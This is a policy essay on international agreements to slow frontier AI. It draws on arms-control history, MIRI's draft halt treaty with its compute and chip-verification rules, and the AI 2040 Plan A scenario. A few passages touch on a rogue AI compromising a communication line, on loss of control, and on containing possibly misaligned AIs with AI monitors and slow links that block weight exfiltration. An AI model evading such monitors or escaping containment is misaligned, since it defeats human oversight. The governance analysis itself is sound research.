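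Rich Girven, who described the first 52 runs of RAND's exercises, says their goal is "not prediction but preparedness". Smith and colleagues add that games are useful when nobody yet knows which factors matter, so they wanted players with varied experience.

That is a good defence of using exercises to find problems. If even one unrepresentative group notices that a rogue AI could compromise the line to Beijing, planners can start working on a safer one. But the defence doesn't support citing the exercises as evidence that governments would race or cooperate.

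Exercises have an advantage over written scenarios because people who have to defend a decision to the rest of the table are more likely to raise obstacles to it. An author who needs Brazil to support a treaty can simply write that it does, but a player representing Brazil can refuse. The author might also overlook how embarrassing it would be for ministers to turn against a company they had funded.

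Researchers could learn more about cause and effect from games designed as experiments. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* describes Tantalus, a game about deterrence in which players first choose an action and then receive threats from other players. With enough players, researchers can study whether the threats work. In a similar game about AI, researchers could give some groups a reliable inspection report and others only China's promise, then compare how many agree to a pause. RAND has considered repeating the cyberattack crisis with players who can quickly find out who is responsible, which would be a step in this direction.

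## What arms control history says about rivals accepting limits

Unlike players in an exercise, who lose nothing by agreeing to a pause, real governments have sometimes given up weapons they could have built. Writers on AI cite these cases as evidence for and against a slowdown. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) reviews many of them as models for an AI treaty.

| Agreement | What it limited | Who was ahead | How parties checked | Time in force and ending |
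|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Battleships and aircraft carriers | United States and Britain | No inspectors | 13 years; Japan withdrew |
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | All nuclear work that could lead to bombs | United States | International ownership and inspection | None; the Soviet Union refused |
| SALT I, 1972 | Missile launchers | Soviet Union in launchers, United States in warheads | Satellites | 5 years; the Senate never ratified its successor |
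| ABM Treaty, 1972 | Missile defences | Neither side clearly | Satellites | 30 years; the United States withdrew |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Biological weapons | Neither side clearly | No inspectors | Still in force, despite a huge Soviet violation |
| START, 1991 | Long-range nuclear weapons | Rough parity | Satellites and inspectors | 15 years; ran out in 2009 |
| New START, 2010 | The same, at lower levels | Rough parity | Satellites and inspectors | 15 years; Russia suspended it in 2023 and it expired in 2026 |
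| Iran nuclear deal, 2015 | Iran's uranium enrichment | Iran's opponents | Inspectors | Just over 2 years; the United States withdrew |

### A leader offers control and the laggard refuses

In June 1946, the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to put the technology under international control. An international authority would own the world's uranium mines and run the plants that could make bomb material. Bernard Baruch, the American negotiator at the United Nations, added penalties for violators that no member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would start destroying its bombs only once the system was in place.

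Five days later, according to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed the reverse order, a ban first and checks afterwards. The United States feared a secret Soviet bomb, and it wanted its own bombs to offset the Soviet army in Europe. The Soviet Union feared foreign inspectors and a United Nations in which most members sided with the Americans.

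The order of steps in the Baruch Plan mattered because the first was a survey of Soviet uranium. Henry Wallace, the American secretary of commerce, complained that the Soviet Union had only two bargaining chips, the secrecy of its uranium reserves and of its scientific progress. The plan asked it to give up both before the United States decided whether to continue. *Cold War to Code War*, by the campaign group ControlAI, calls giving up this kind of sovereignty largely symbolic, but Stalin would have lost secrets he could bargain with.

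In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) doubt that better diplomacy would have saved the Baruch Plan. Stalin was committed to building a bomb and thought he could catch up. American officials felt little urgency because they expected their monopoly to last for many years. In 1948, a year before the first Soviet bomb test, General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, compared Soviet industry to an oxcart and American industry to an automobile.

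This is the closest precedent for Aschenbrenner's plan to offer China a deal once the United States is clearly winning, and it is discouraging. His own comparison, Atoms for Peace, gives the plan little support. Summerscales (2026) notes in *The Race to Nonproliferation* that the Soviet Union rejected that offer as propaganda, and that India and Pakistan later used peaceful nuclear assistance for weapons programmes.

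### Why Japan accepted a smaller navy

In 1922, by contrast, Japan agreed to stay behind the United States and Britain. The Washington Naval Treaty allowed Japan 315,000 tons of battleships and battlecruisers, 60% of the limit for each of the other two, though Japanese planners thought they needed 70% to win a war against the United States.

Without a treaty, though, Japan might have had much less. The United States had announced plans for a fleet of 50 modern battleships, while Japan planned 16 battleships and battlecruisers, about a third as many. Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister who led Japan's delegation, knew that Japan would lose a building race. The National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* adds that he saw that mutual limits would make the American fleet less of a threat.

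The United States worried about Japan's growing power in Asia, but Congress didn't want to pay for a new fleet. As part of the deal at the Washington Conference, the Americans promised not to build new fortifications in the western Pacific, which left Japan dominant there. Charles Evans Hughes, the secretary of state, accepted this because he believed Congress would never fund the bases, according to The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later*. Hughes also had an unusual advantage, because American codebreakers were reading Japan's telegrams and knew the lowest naval ratio it would accept.

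A rival's warships are easier to count than to weigh. Italy built cruisers well over the Washington Naval Treaty's 10,000-ton limit and misreported their size. The treaty also set no limit on the number of cruisers, so navies competed to build the largest ones it allowed. A cap on the compute used to train an AI could similarly lead developers to compete in ways the cap doesn't restrict. Finke points out that AI would keep improving under such a cap because developers would find better data and algorithms.

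Many Japanese officers and nationalists saw the ratio as a humiliation. In 1930 a nationalist shot the prime minister, Hamaguchi Osachi, after he had accepted further naval limits. Japan gave notice of withdrawal in December 1934, and the treaty ended two years later.

### From the missile gap to inspections

American officials underestimated how soon the Soviet Union would build an atomic bomb in the 1940s, then overestimated its missile force a decade later. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the second mistake by boasting about his missile factories. John F. Kennedy campaigned in 1960 on the "missile gap", the claim that the United States had fallen behind. President Eisenhower had spy-plane photographs that cast doubt on the claim, but he kept them secret. In 1961, satellite photographs showed that the Soviet Union was not ahead. By then the mistaken estimate had helped start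 a real arms race, in which the United States built about 1,000 long-range missiles and the Soviet Union spent the 1960s catching up.

The same kind of satellite made the first missile limits possible, because each country could count the other's launchers without sending anyone in. SALT I (the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks) froze the number of launchers for five years. The Americans feared a continued Soviet build-up, and the Soviets feared American technology. But SALT I didn't limit warheads, and both countries fitted more of them to each missile.

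Each country relied on its own satellites, so both promised not to interfere with the other's. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft AI treaty, includes a similar rule.

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty is an especially relevant precedent because it limited a technology that might have undermined mutual assured destruction. Each side feared that a rival with good defences could strike first and then shoot down whatever missiles survived. Many people have the same fear about superintelligence. However, missile defence needed enormous radars that took years to build. American satellites spotted an illegal Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk in 1983, before it was working, and the Soviet Union eventually dismantled it. The treaty lasted until 2002, when President George W. Bush withdrew to build defences against terrorists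 and hostile smaller states.

Satellites can't see how many warheads are inside a missile, so the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) also needed inspectors. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes how Washington and Moscow exchanged lists of their weapons, then checked them with satellites, site visits and radar that tracked test flights. They had first tried inspections on intermediate-range missiles, where the stakes were lower. Baker finds no known major failure in the strongest nuclear verification systems, which caught the few known attempts at serious cheating, though other violations may have gone unnoticed.

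New START had good inspections, but the war in Ukraine still disrupted it. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, accusing the United States of breaking the treaty. Finke also finds that none of the treaties he surveyed sets conditions for ending the whole agreement once it has achieved its purpose. A temporary slowdown would need such conditions, and its negotiators couldn't copy them from any of these treaties.

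### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention shows how badly a ban can fail if nobody can check compliance. The United States had given up its biological weapons in 1969, partly because it had nuclear weapons and thought biological ones added little. The Soviet Union feared falling behind in biology. It signed the convention and then greatly expanded its programme, hiding much of it inside Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation with tens of thousands of employees.

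In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned how large the biological weapons programme was only after a senior scientist defected in 1989, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had violated the Biological Weapons Convention.

No country has ever formally left the Biological Weapons Convention, yet the Soviet Union secretly violated it, so a treaty's lifespan can be a poor measure of its success. The military value of the Soviet weapons was doubtful, which suggests that governments may cheat even for little gain if the chance of getting caught is small enough. Even a right to inspect may not help if governments are reluctant to use it. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets members demand inspections of suspicious sites, but *Verifying International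 Agreements on AI* (2025) reports that none has taken place.

### A deal that failed although the inspections worked

In 2015, Iran agreed to enrich less uranium in return for relief from economic sanctions. Its opponents feared an Iranian bomb, and Iran feared isolation and attack. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits, but President Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in May 2018. Leaving was easy because President Obama hadn't asked the Senate to approve the deal as a treaty. Iran later went far beyond the limits.

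The deal is an imperfect precedent because only one side limited its technology. But it shows that a country can keep its promises, pass inspections and still lose the benefits after a foreign election. China would have good reason to remember this if the United States offered future benefits in exchange for a slowdown.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an essay about *AI 2040*, cites the Iran deal and New START as reasons to finish the work of a slowdown within a decade or two. The two START treaties lasted about that long, but the Iran deal suggests that negotiators should also plan for a much earlier collapse.

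### Two models for an international AI body

The IAEA, founded in 1957, is a weaker version of the authority proposed in the Baruch Plan because it inspects nuclear material but doesn't own the industry. Countries declare what they have and where it is, and inspectors measure it. At first the agency focused on declared sites and repeatedly missed secret ones. Iraq came close to building a bomb despite inspections, which led governments to strengthen the agency's powers, as Baker describes.

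An AI agency could work similarly, checking declared data centres and investigating suspected hidden ones. But the IAEA mainly checks countries that have promised not to have nuclear weapons, and it doesn't stop the United States, Russia or China from building them. An agency enforcing a slowdown would have to restrain the two strongest AI powers, which is much harder.

An international AI authority would also need excellent researchers. The American report behind the Baruch Plan recommended that the nuclear authority be at the forefront of nuclear science, because one that only enforced rules wouldn't know enough to recognise new threats. This seems even more important for AI, where methods change quickly.

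Intelsat is a model for countries building a technology together. The United States and a group of mostly Western countries founded it in 1964 to own and run communications satellites. Voting power depended on investment, so the United States began with a majority of about 61%, which it later gave up. Other members got a share of the technology and some say in its use. Intelsat became a private company in 2001.

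The Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat and helped found a competing network, Intersputnik, in 1971. Intelsat is therefore a better precedent for an AI project among American allies than for a deal with China. Its members also wanted more satellites, so their cooperation is weak evidence of whether rivals would agree to build less of something.

### Whether both sides would gain

Four conditions recur in the more successful agreements. The rivals were roughly equal, or the one that was behind benefited from a freeze. They could count what they were limiting, cheating would have gained them little, and their leaders could win support for the deal at home.

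Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that nuclear control might have been possible in 1946 under very different circumstances, including military parity. Chinese AI models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average since 2023, according to figures Finke cites. China also has far less compute, so its position looks more like Japan's in 1922 than the Soviet Union's in 1946.

It's harder to see what the leading country would gain from accepting limits. In 1922, the United States gave up ships that Congress didn't want to fund, and in 1969 it gave up biological weapons it didn't think it needed. Advanced AI is commercially valuable and might win wars, so an American government that accepted a slowdown would be giving up something it badly wanted. It would need to be much more worried about losing control of AI than about missing out on the benefits.

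### What inspectors could count

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* contrasts AI with nuclear weapons, where inspectors can rely on physical measurements that experts check independently.

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that AI is in a "dead zone" for arms control. Military and civilian AI look almost identical, so inspectors would have to examine code, training data and the way a country uses its systems. AI is also spread throughout the economy and the armed forces, so these inspections would expose secrets far beyond the system being inspected. By contrast, an IAEA inspector at a nuclear power plant learns little about a country's conventional forces.

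Vaynman and Volpe therefore propose making military AI easier to tell apart from civilian AI instead of trying to limit AI itself. Members of their proposed "AI cartel" of leading states and companies could put digital watermarks in military systems, run them on special chips and submit to audits. Other countries would have to follow the same rules to get advanced military AI from the cartel, much as the Nuclear Suppliers Group attaches conditions to nuclear exports.

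A cartel might help countries count some weapons, but it wouldn't slow frontier development. Watermarks also depend on honesty, because an unmarked system could still be military. Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge that their proposal works only if the first country to reach AGI doesn't gain a massive advantage, but many people who want a slowdown expect that it would.

Baker is more optimistic because he considers a narrower target, the training of large models on thousands of specialised chips. Mechanisms built into the chips might show whether a training run followed the rules without revealing the model or its data. Inspectors would mainly confirm that the chips were where their owners said and that nobody had tampered with them. Baker roughly calculates that the direct cost of these inspections would be at or below what countries already accept for nuclear inspections. The United States and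 the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were, which is a precedent for governments that may not want to disclose where their data centres are.

To prepare for this, engineers would have to finish developing secure and affordable chip mechanisms, and governments would need a small inspection system that they could expand quickly. The strongest nuclear inspection systems all grew out of weaker ones.

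Both arguments can be right because they concern different limits. Rules about how armies use AI probably do fall into the dead zone, while a limit on huge training runs looks more like START. But that limit would weaken as algorithms improved. Astral Codex Ten warns that once people can train a dangerous AI on a university's hardware, anyone could be hiding a project. Verifying an AI treaty would then be more like verifying the ban on biological weapons.

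### The rewards for cheating

Aschenbrenner's fear of breakout makes sense only if cheating on AI limits is far more rewarding than cheating on nuclear limits is for countries with large arsenals. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that governments may see enough benefit in cheating to spend billions of dollars evading checks.

How much a cheater gains depends on when the deal begins. Suppose a secret project has a tenth of a leading company's compute and, for simplicity, makes progress at a tenth of the speed. If humans still do the research, it makes about five weeks of progress in a year. If it already has AI with a progress multiplier of 25, it makes two and a half years of progress in the same time. Even a fairly small project could then become dangerous before inspectors found it. That is a strong reason for governments to agree on limits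 before AI can automate research, although they may not be frightened enough to do so by then.

### Selling a deal at home

Truman chose Baruch largely because Congress and conservatives trusted him. Baruch then insisted on penalties that members of the Security Council could not veto, which made the plan even less acceptable to Moscow. An American president negotiating an AI treaty could face the same problem, since ratification requires a two-thirds vote in the Senate. A deal that avoids the Senate is easier to make, but the next president can abandon it, as Trump did with the Iran nuclear deal.

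AI companies would also have a lot to lose from a slowdown. Vaynman and Volpe argue that companies often accept rules to win customers or avoid exclusion from a market. The American chemical industry, for example, faced losses of up to $600 million a year if it stayed outside the Chemical Weapons Convention, so it had a reason to support rules that still let it sell its main products. An AI slowdown, by contrast, would delay the products that investors are paying for, so a government might have to offer companies something in return, such as public contracts or guaranteed access to compute for permitted work.

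## Proposals for an international halt to frontier development

A halt to frontier development would stop countries from building something that doesn't exist yet, whereas most arms control treaties have limited weapons that countries already had. The most detailed proposals for a halt come from researchers at MIRI, who think that building superintelligence any time soon would probably cause human extinction.

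### Four courses compared

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, compare four ways in which governments might respond to advanced AI. They rate how likely each is to end in catastrophe:

| Course | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting tyranny or other bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
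| Light regulation of private companies | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Standoff kept by threats of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

The national project has the most preconditions. The United States would have to keep a substantial lead, prevent theft, avoid sabotage and war, control the AI during an intelligence explosion, and turn its technical superiority into stable control over other countries. If each of the five had an independent 80% chance of success, the chance of all five succeeding would be only about one in three.

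The standoff resembles mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) and requires the same ability to detect and disrupt a rival's project in time. Each project's security would also have to stop terrorists but not rival governments. Light regulation needs no preparation, but Barnett and Scher have seen no credible account of how it could last once private AI systems affect national security.

Barnett and Scher prefer a halt because it would give researchers time, perhaps decades, to learn how to control superintelligence before anyone builds it. A halt requires political will, a way to monitor chips worldwide and the legal power to shut projects down. Because the political will was missing, Barnett and Scher ask governments to start by building an "off switch", meaning the technology, laws and institutions that would let governments stop dangerous projects if they chose to.

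The ratings are the authors' own judgements, and they seem uneven. The halt scores low on the assumption that it holds, while the national project scores high largely because it might go wrong. A halt that collapsed after five years could leave several countries with large stocks of chips and a strong reason to race.

### Limits on training

In November 2025, Scher and Barnett, with David Abecassis and Brian Abeyta, drafted a treaty for such a halt, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The United States and China would lead a coalition and initially be the only members of its Executive Council, where each would have a veto. A technical body would run the inspections and propose changes to the rules.

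The draft measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic such as multiplying two numbers.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must approve the run, which may use only listed methods |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

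Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so the ban would have covered some existing models even in 2025. The proposal sets the limit low because nobody can predict how large a training run has to be to produce a dangerous model. People could keep using existing models, and the technical body could allow exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medical technology.

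### Registering chips

Each country would have to move every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s into declared facilities within 120 days. The H100 is an Nvidia AI chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists would be affected. Owners could keep their chips, but each country would submit a register of the chips' locations and serial numbers and update it every 90 days. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory onwards, and any factory they couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

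The 16-chip limit follows from the limits on training, because a cluster that small would need two years to complete a banned run. An appendix suggests registering the largest clusters first, since they could break the rules soonest:

| Cluster size in H100s | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Target for registration |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
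| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

Ten hidden sets of 16 chips could finish a banned training run in 73 days if someone linked them efficiently. The draft therefore treats chips that work together over a network as one cluster, and it restricts research into training across scattered sites.

### Checking declared data centres

According to the RAND working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, inspectors verifying an agreement have to confirm that declared chips are being used as their owners say and that there are no large undeclared uses of AI chips.

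Suppose a company reports that 10,000 chips spent a month running a chatbot. Inspectors could record the data passing between the chips and compare it with the company's report. They could also rerun a sample of the reported work on computers that both governments trust and check whether the results match. Power meters would help them estimate the site's total computing. If the chatbot accounted for only 60% of that total, the company would have to explain the rest.

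The draft agreement adds a cruder method, in which inspectors could require slow cables between chips. With 2025 algorithms, training a model requires much faster connections between chips than running one does. If inspectors still couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

### Finding hidden ones

An H100 uses about 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need 70 megawatts before cooling. According to the draft, intelligence agencies can probably find sites with as few as 10,000 H100s by their size, heat and power lines. The draft describes detection as uncertain for sites with 1,000, and says those with fewer than 100 could be quite difficult to find. For these, inspectors would rely more on sales records, interviews and whistleblowers.

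If the coalition suspected a site, it could call a challenge inspection, and the host country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours. But the Executive Council must approve each inspection by consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory. This is a serious weakness in a treaty that has to reassure these two countries about each other. Both would also run their own intelligence operations, and a veto would itself look suspicious, but neither is as good as an inspection inside the site.

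### How long the technology would take

Governments could start using whistleblower programmes, interviews and ordinary intelligence work fairly quickly. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests copying an American financial regulator that pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects. According to the RAND paper, cheats could probably get around monitoring devices built into or attached to chips until engineers make substantial progress.

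Estimates of how long that would take depend heavily on a 2024 report by Onni Aarne and colleagues. The draft agreement uses the report's estimate of two to five years to develop chip mechanisms that could withstand secret tampering by a capable state. It adds a hoped-for one or two years for engineers to fit them to existing chips, for a total of three to seven. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites the same report for 18 months to four years of development and four years of deployment, and puts the total at six to eight years or more. In the meantime, inspectors would have to work inside data centres or confirm that the chips were off.

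Growing stocks of chips could make a halt unstable before then. In the model in *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), countries can sustain a pause as long as the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains from cooperating. As computing power grows, a secret project needs less time to reach the level at which development was paused, so other countries have less time to respond. In one example, cooperation is sustainable for just under 19 months, less than even the most optimistic total above. That number depends on the example's assumptions, but the result supports the draft's provision letting the Executive Council cap chip production.

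### Banning research

Better algorithms would gradually undermine a limit on computing power, so the draft also proposes restricting research. It cites an estimate that the number of operations needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁴ operations today would need only 10²² in a little over four years. Anyone with 16 H100s could then train it in about a week without telling inspectors.

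The restrictions cover research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, and research into better AI chips. The technical body would ban some of this work and allow the rest under monitoring. Research on specific uses, such as drug discovery, would remain unrestricted.

Such a ban would be hard to enforce because useful experiments can be small. Scher cites a finding that around half of the algorithmic advances used in the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took less computing power to develop than eight H100 chips provide. A cluster that size would be legal and effectively undetectable.

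Scher's catalogue of 28 possible ways to enforce a ban includes automated code reviews, resident auditors and sting operations. One of the most useful would be checking training runs on declared clusters for unfamiliar methods. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail at larger scale, so a group working in secret would want to test its discoveries on a big cluster. Inspectors would be watching most big clusters.

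The number of people to watch is also manageable. The draft estimates that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, and most researchers would probably obey the law. Scher guesses that a ban would cut frontier research effort to 1–10% of its previous level. If progress slowed in proportion, the four years above would become at least 40.

This argument gets much weaker once AI can do the research. A secret project would then need chips and a copy of a capable model, but not human experts. In 2025, existing AIs weren't obviously capable enough for this to matter much, according to the draft. By June 2026, Scher expected AI to be doing a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement took effect. Finding hidden data centres would then matter far more than interviewing researchers.

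### Countries that stay out

The draft estimates that a Chinese company would catch up only about six months into an American pause. If China paused too, another country would probably catch up within a couple of years. The draft therefore proposes a worldwide halt.

Member countries could own and use monitored chips. The coalition would refuse to sell AI chips, or the equipment for making them, to non-members, but non-members could still rent monitored chips remotely. If a country tried to build superintelligence anyway, members could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, use cyberattacks or military strikes against its AI hardware. Other members would promise not to retaliate.

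A member could leave with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large chip clusters. It's hard to imagine the United States or China doing this in order to leave. Threatening to attack either of them would be about as dangerous as under MAIM, although the treaty would make clear what counted as a violation. The low risk of war in Barnett and Scher's table therefore looks optimistic.

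### What a government would have to believe

A government gives up nothing by stopping if it expects even the winner of a race to lose control of its AI, but few governments will be certain of this. The draft argues that even a 10% chance of extinction should be reason enough to stop, because regulators already take strict precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely.

For illustration, suppose a government values a successful halt at 0, winning safely at 60, a rival's safe win at −50 and loss of control at −100. The table shows the average value of racing, and the government prefers a halt wherever that value is below 0.

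| Chance of finishing first | 5% risk of losing control | 10% risk | 50% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 42 | 34 | −26 |
| 50% | −0.3 | −6 | −48 |
| 10% | −42 | −45 | −70 |

A country that expects to lose prefers a halt whatever the risk, much like China in *AI 2027*. A country that expects to win will race if it puts the risk at 5% or 10%, and prefers a halt only above about 33%. An argument for a halt that persuades a government that puts the risk at 50% would therefore not persuade an equally rational one that puts it at 5%.

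A supporter of the draft could reply that human extinction is far more than twice as bad as a rival's victory. If loss of control counts as −1,000, the likely winner slightly prefers a halt even when the risk is 5%. But this assumes that the halt removes all the danger. If a government thinks there is a 5% chance that a covert project will cause a disaster during the halt, stopping would not reduce a 5% risk, though it would still greatly reduce a 50% risk.

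A government that isn't convinced a halt is needed could still build the off switch, so that it can stop development if new evidence changes its mind. An appendix to the draft describes how countries could start with hotlines, information exchanges and verification research, and agree on binding limits later.

### Delayed benefits and a later pause

A halt would delay new medicines and economic growth, possibly for decades. The proposal acknowledges this loss but argues that racing would be worse. Existing AI and many specialised systems would remain available, which would reduce the loss. The proposal doesn't estimate how large the loss would be, and someone with a serious illness might reasonably judge a five-year delay very differently from a 30-year one.

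The authors concede that a pause of around five years might reduce the risk substantially, but they want a treaty that can last longer if alignment turns out to be hard. A short halt might be enough if AI could do the alignment research, but they argue that early systems may not be good enough and more capable ones may be too dangerous to trust.

Governments could also wait until AI is closer to being dangerous. Proponents of the 2025 draft reply that checking whether someone is training a new model is much easier than checking whether an existing one is doing forbidden research. Once a dangerous model exists, inspectors also have to monitor how people use it. This is a good argument for acting early, but it means that the draft becomes less adequate as models improve.

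### Ending the halt

In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers could build it safely, as a 2026 version of the draft agreement notes. The draft suggests several conditions for lifting the halt:

- Alignment researchers have a record of solving problems over several years.
- Experts agree that methods for aligning superintelligence work.
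- Strong controls prevent misuse and the spread of dangerous AI.
- A cautious, globally monitored project is ready to do the development.

These are sensible aims, but governments could argue for years about whether they had met them. Finke recommends an initial term of five years, during which a new organisation would propose more precise conditions. If the parties couldn't agree on those conditions, they could extend the term by two years. Finke would also shorten the notice period for withdrawal to four months, so that members could respond if an outsider began to catch up. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long.

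A deadlock would prolong the halt under the draft but could end it under Finke's plan. The draft keeps the halt in place until the United States and China both agree to relax it, so either could refuse in order to hold the other back. Finke's agreement could end without any evidence that AI had become safer, and companies that expected this could spend the five years preparing to race.

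## AI 2040: a slowdown agreed by the United States and China

MIRI's draft treaty would stop frontier development until researchers learn how to make superintelligence safe. In *AI 2040: Plan A*, Larsen, Kokotajlo and their colleagues propose letting AI keep improving, but more slowly and with the US and Chinese governments monitoring it. They doubt that a treaty between the two countries would last for many decades, so they want the countries to solve the safety problems while it is in force.

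The AI Futures Project subtitled its announcement "The least bad plan we currently know of". The authors see a 5–20% chance that governments will do something like Plan A, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), an 80,000 Hours interview with Kokotajlo. Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at about 15% even if governments do so.

### Five plans for a new president

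In the scenario, AI is the main issue in the American election of 2028. The new president has five options:

| Plan | What the United States does |
|---|---|
| D ("default") | Lets its companies race through an intelligence explosion |
| C ("burn the lead") | Adds safety rules, but only as many as it can afford without falling behind China |
| B | Does the same, and sabotages Chinese AI to gain more time |
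| A | Agrees with China on a long, supervised slowdown |
| S ("shut it all down") | Stops frontier development |

Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026), a review of the plan and its critics, describes Plan D as mostly the path the world is still on and Plan C as roughly the *AI 2027* scenario with a bit more awareness. MIRI's treaty is a version of Plan S.

The United States could also try to negotiate first and fall back on Plan B, C or D if the talks failed. AI 2040 includes a short scenario for each of these three plans. In all three, the talks fail because the United States won't let China check US compliance.

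The authors have more sympathy for Plan S. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that he might switch to it if he became convinced that a stable deal could last for decades. He mainly worries that a complete stop would collapse and the race would resume. He also thinks a covert project would eventually overtake a world that had stopped, whereas under Plan A the legal projects can speed up if needed to stay ahead.

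### From a six-month pause to superintelligence

The deal begins in 2029 with a pause of about six months. Companies stop training new models, and engineers convert existing data centres so that they can only run models that are already trained. The two governments tell each other where their chips are and take joint control of the supply of new ones. Only a few companies design AI chips and few factories can make them, so inspectors can make sure new chips go only to licensed data centres, which both countries monitor.

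Kokotajlo estimates that the first monitoring equipment would cost less than $10 billion, and that monitoring would add 0.1–1% to the price of each new data centre. If the equipment weren't ready, inspectors could check that the chips were switched off, but then nobody could use them for perhaps 6 to 18 months.

Companies also have to publish how they train their AI and post records of their research online almost as it happens, but they keep the model weights secret. Kokotajlo argues that a few government auditors could mistake a dangerous experiment for harmless safety research, while a rival company would have the expertise and the motive to point out the danger. Publication also lets other companies and countries catch up, which AI 2040 favors as a guard against a monopoly on advanced AI. Each country continues to regulate its own companies.

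In the early 2030s, AI improves under a capability limit that both countries raise at the same time. Most of the improvement comes from more compute, because the deal restricts dangerous new algorithms. Progress is slow only compared with an intelligence explosion. The economy grows by about 85% in 2032–33, and by 2036–37 only 8% of Americans have paid jobs. The government supports people with a "citizens' dividend".

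Growth that fast could start another arms race. Astral Codex Ten calculates that if the two economies started out equal and America's grew by 150% a year while China's grew by 100%, America's would be nine times as large as China's after ten years. The countries therefore limit growth to one doubling a year and keep most of the new robot industry in zones that everyone can inspect.

When AI reaches roughly the level of the best human experts, the countries pause again. Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the plan and the Astral Codex Ten essay, dates this pause to the mid-2030s, while Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours it came in the late 2030s. The authors think people could contain such AI even if it were misaligned. AIs from other companies would watch it, and the data centres' outside connections would be so slow that copying out the weights would take decades.

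Huge numbers of these AIs then work on alignment. Kokotajlo doubts that human researchers alone could solve it in a decade, but thinks it plausible that a billion trustworthy AIs, each thinking 100 times faster than a person, could do it in a few years. If the AIs can't solve alignment, the pause continues.

Around 2040, the governments become convinced that the AIs are aligned and give them the final say over matters such as nuclear weapons, so that no leader can use these in a coup. People still make ordinary policy. The AIs begin an intelligence explosion soon afterwards, though Alexander says this timing is only for the story, and that the explosion should be delayed until 2100 if necessary.

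*AI 2040*, like *AI 2027*, ends with governments handing power to AIs. In *AI 2040*, people write the treaty first and then have about a decade to find out whether the AIs deserve that power, whereas in *AI 2027* AIs write the treaty and people have a few months to find out.

### Why Washington and Beijing might sign

AI 2040 is meant to portray China's agreement realistically, but it partly assumes America's. As Astral Codex Ten explains, the scenario assumes a wise and far-sighted American government, then works out how everyone else would respond. It is therefore much better evidence about what a frightened American government could achieve than about whether the United States will have one.

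In the scenario, the American government has watched AI advance faster than anyone can manage, and it fears losing control. Kokotajlo thinks an official who doesn't share this fear might still support the deal to avoid war or the end of American democracy, two dangers that Katzke and Futerman also described. The people who would have to approve the deal are also those who might end up in charge of the superintelligence, and Kokotajlo admits that the argument is weakest for them.

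China has similar worries and is also losing the race, so an enforced tie would be better for it than an American victory. Under the deal, China sees the American companies' algorithms. The United States keeps more compute than China, but its lead shrinks from ten times as much to less than twice as much. According to Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* (2026), an essay by the researcher Tom Davidson, the American share of world compute falls from 80% before the deal to 35% in 2040, while China's rises from 8% to 20%.

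China's leaders may not think they are losing. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026), a critical blog post, estimates that American AI models are about eight months ahead, but points out that China leads in batteries, electricity, industrial robots and much else. A confident, rising China might see no reason to accept one of the most intrusive agreements in history. One of the plan's authors replied that if China did catch up, the United States would have more reason to want a deal.

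That is a fair reply, but it means the two governments may want a deal at different times. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that China's leaders probably think time is on their side now. He expects them to change their minds once they see that they can't match American compute. By then, American leaders might be confident of winning, as they are in *AI 2027*. He guesses that the United States is less likely than China to want a deal.

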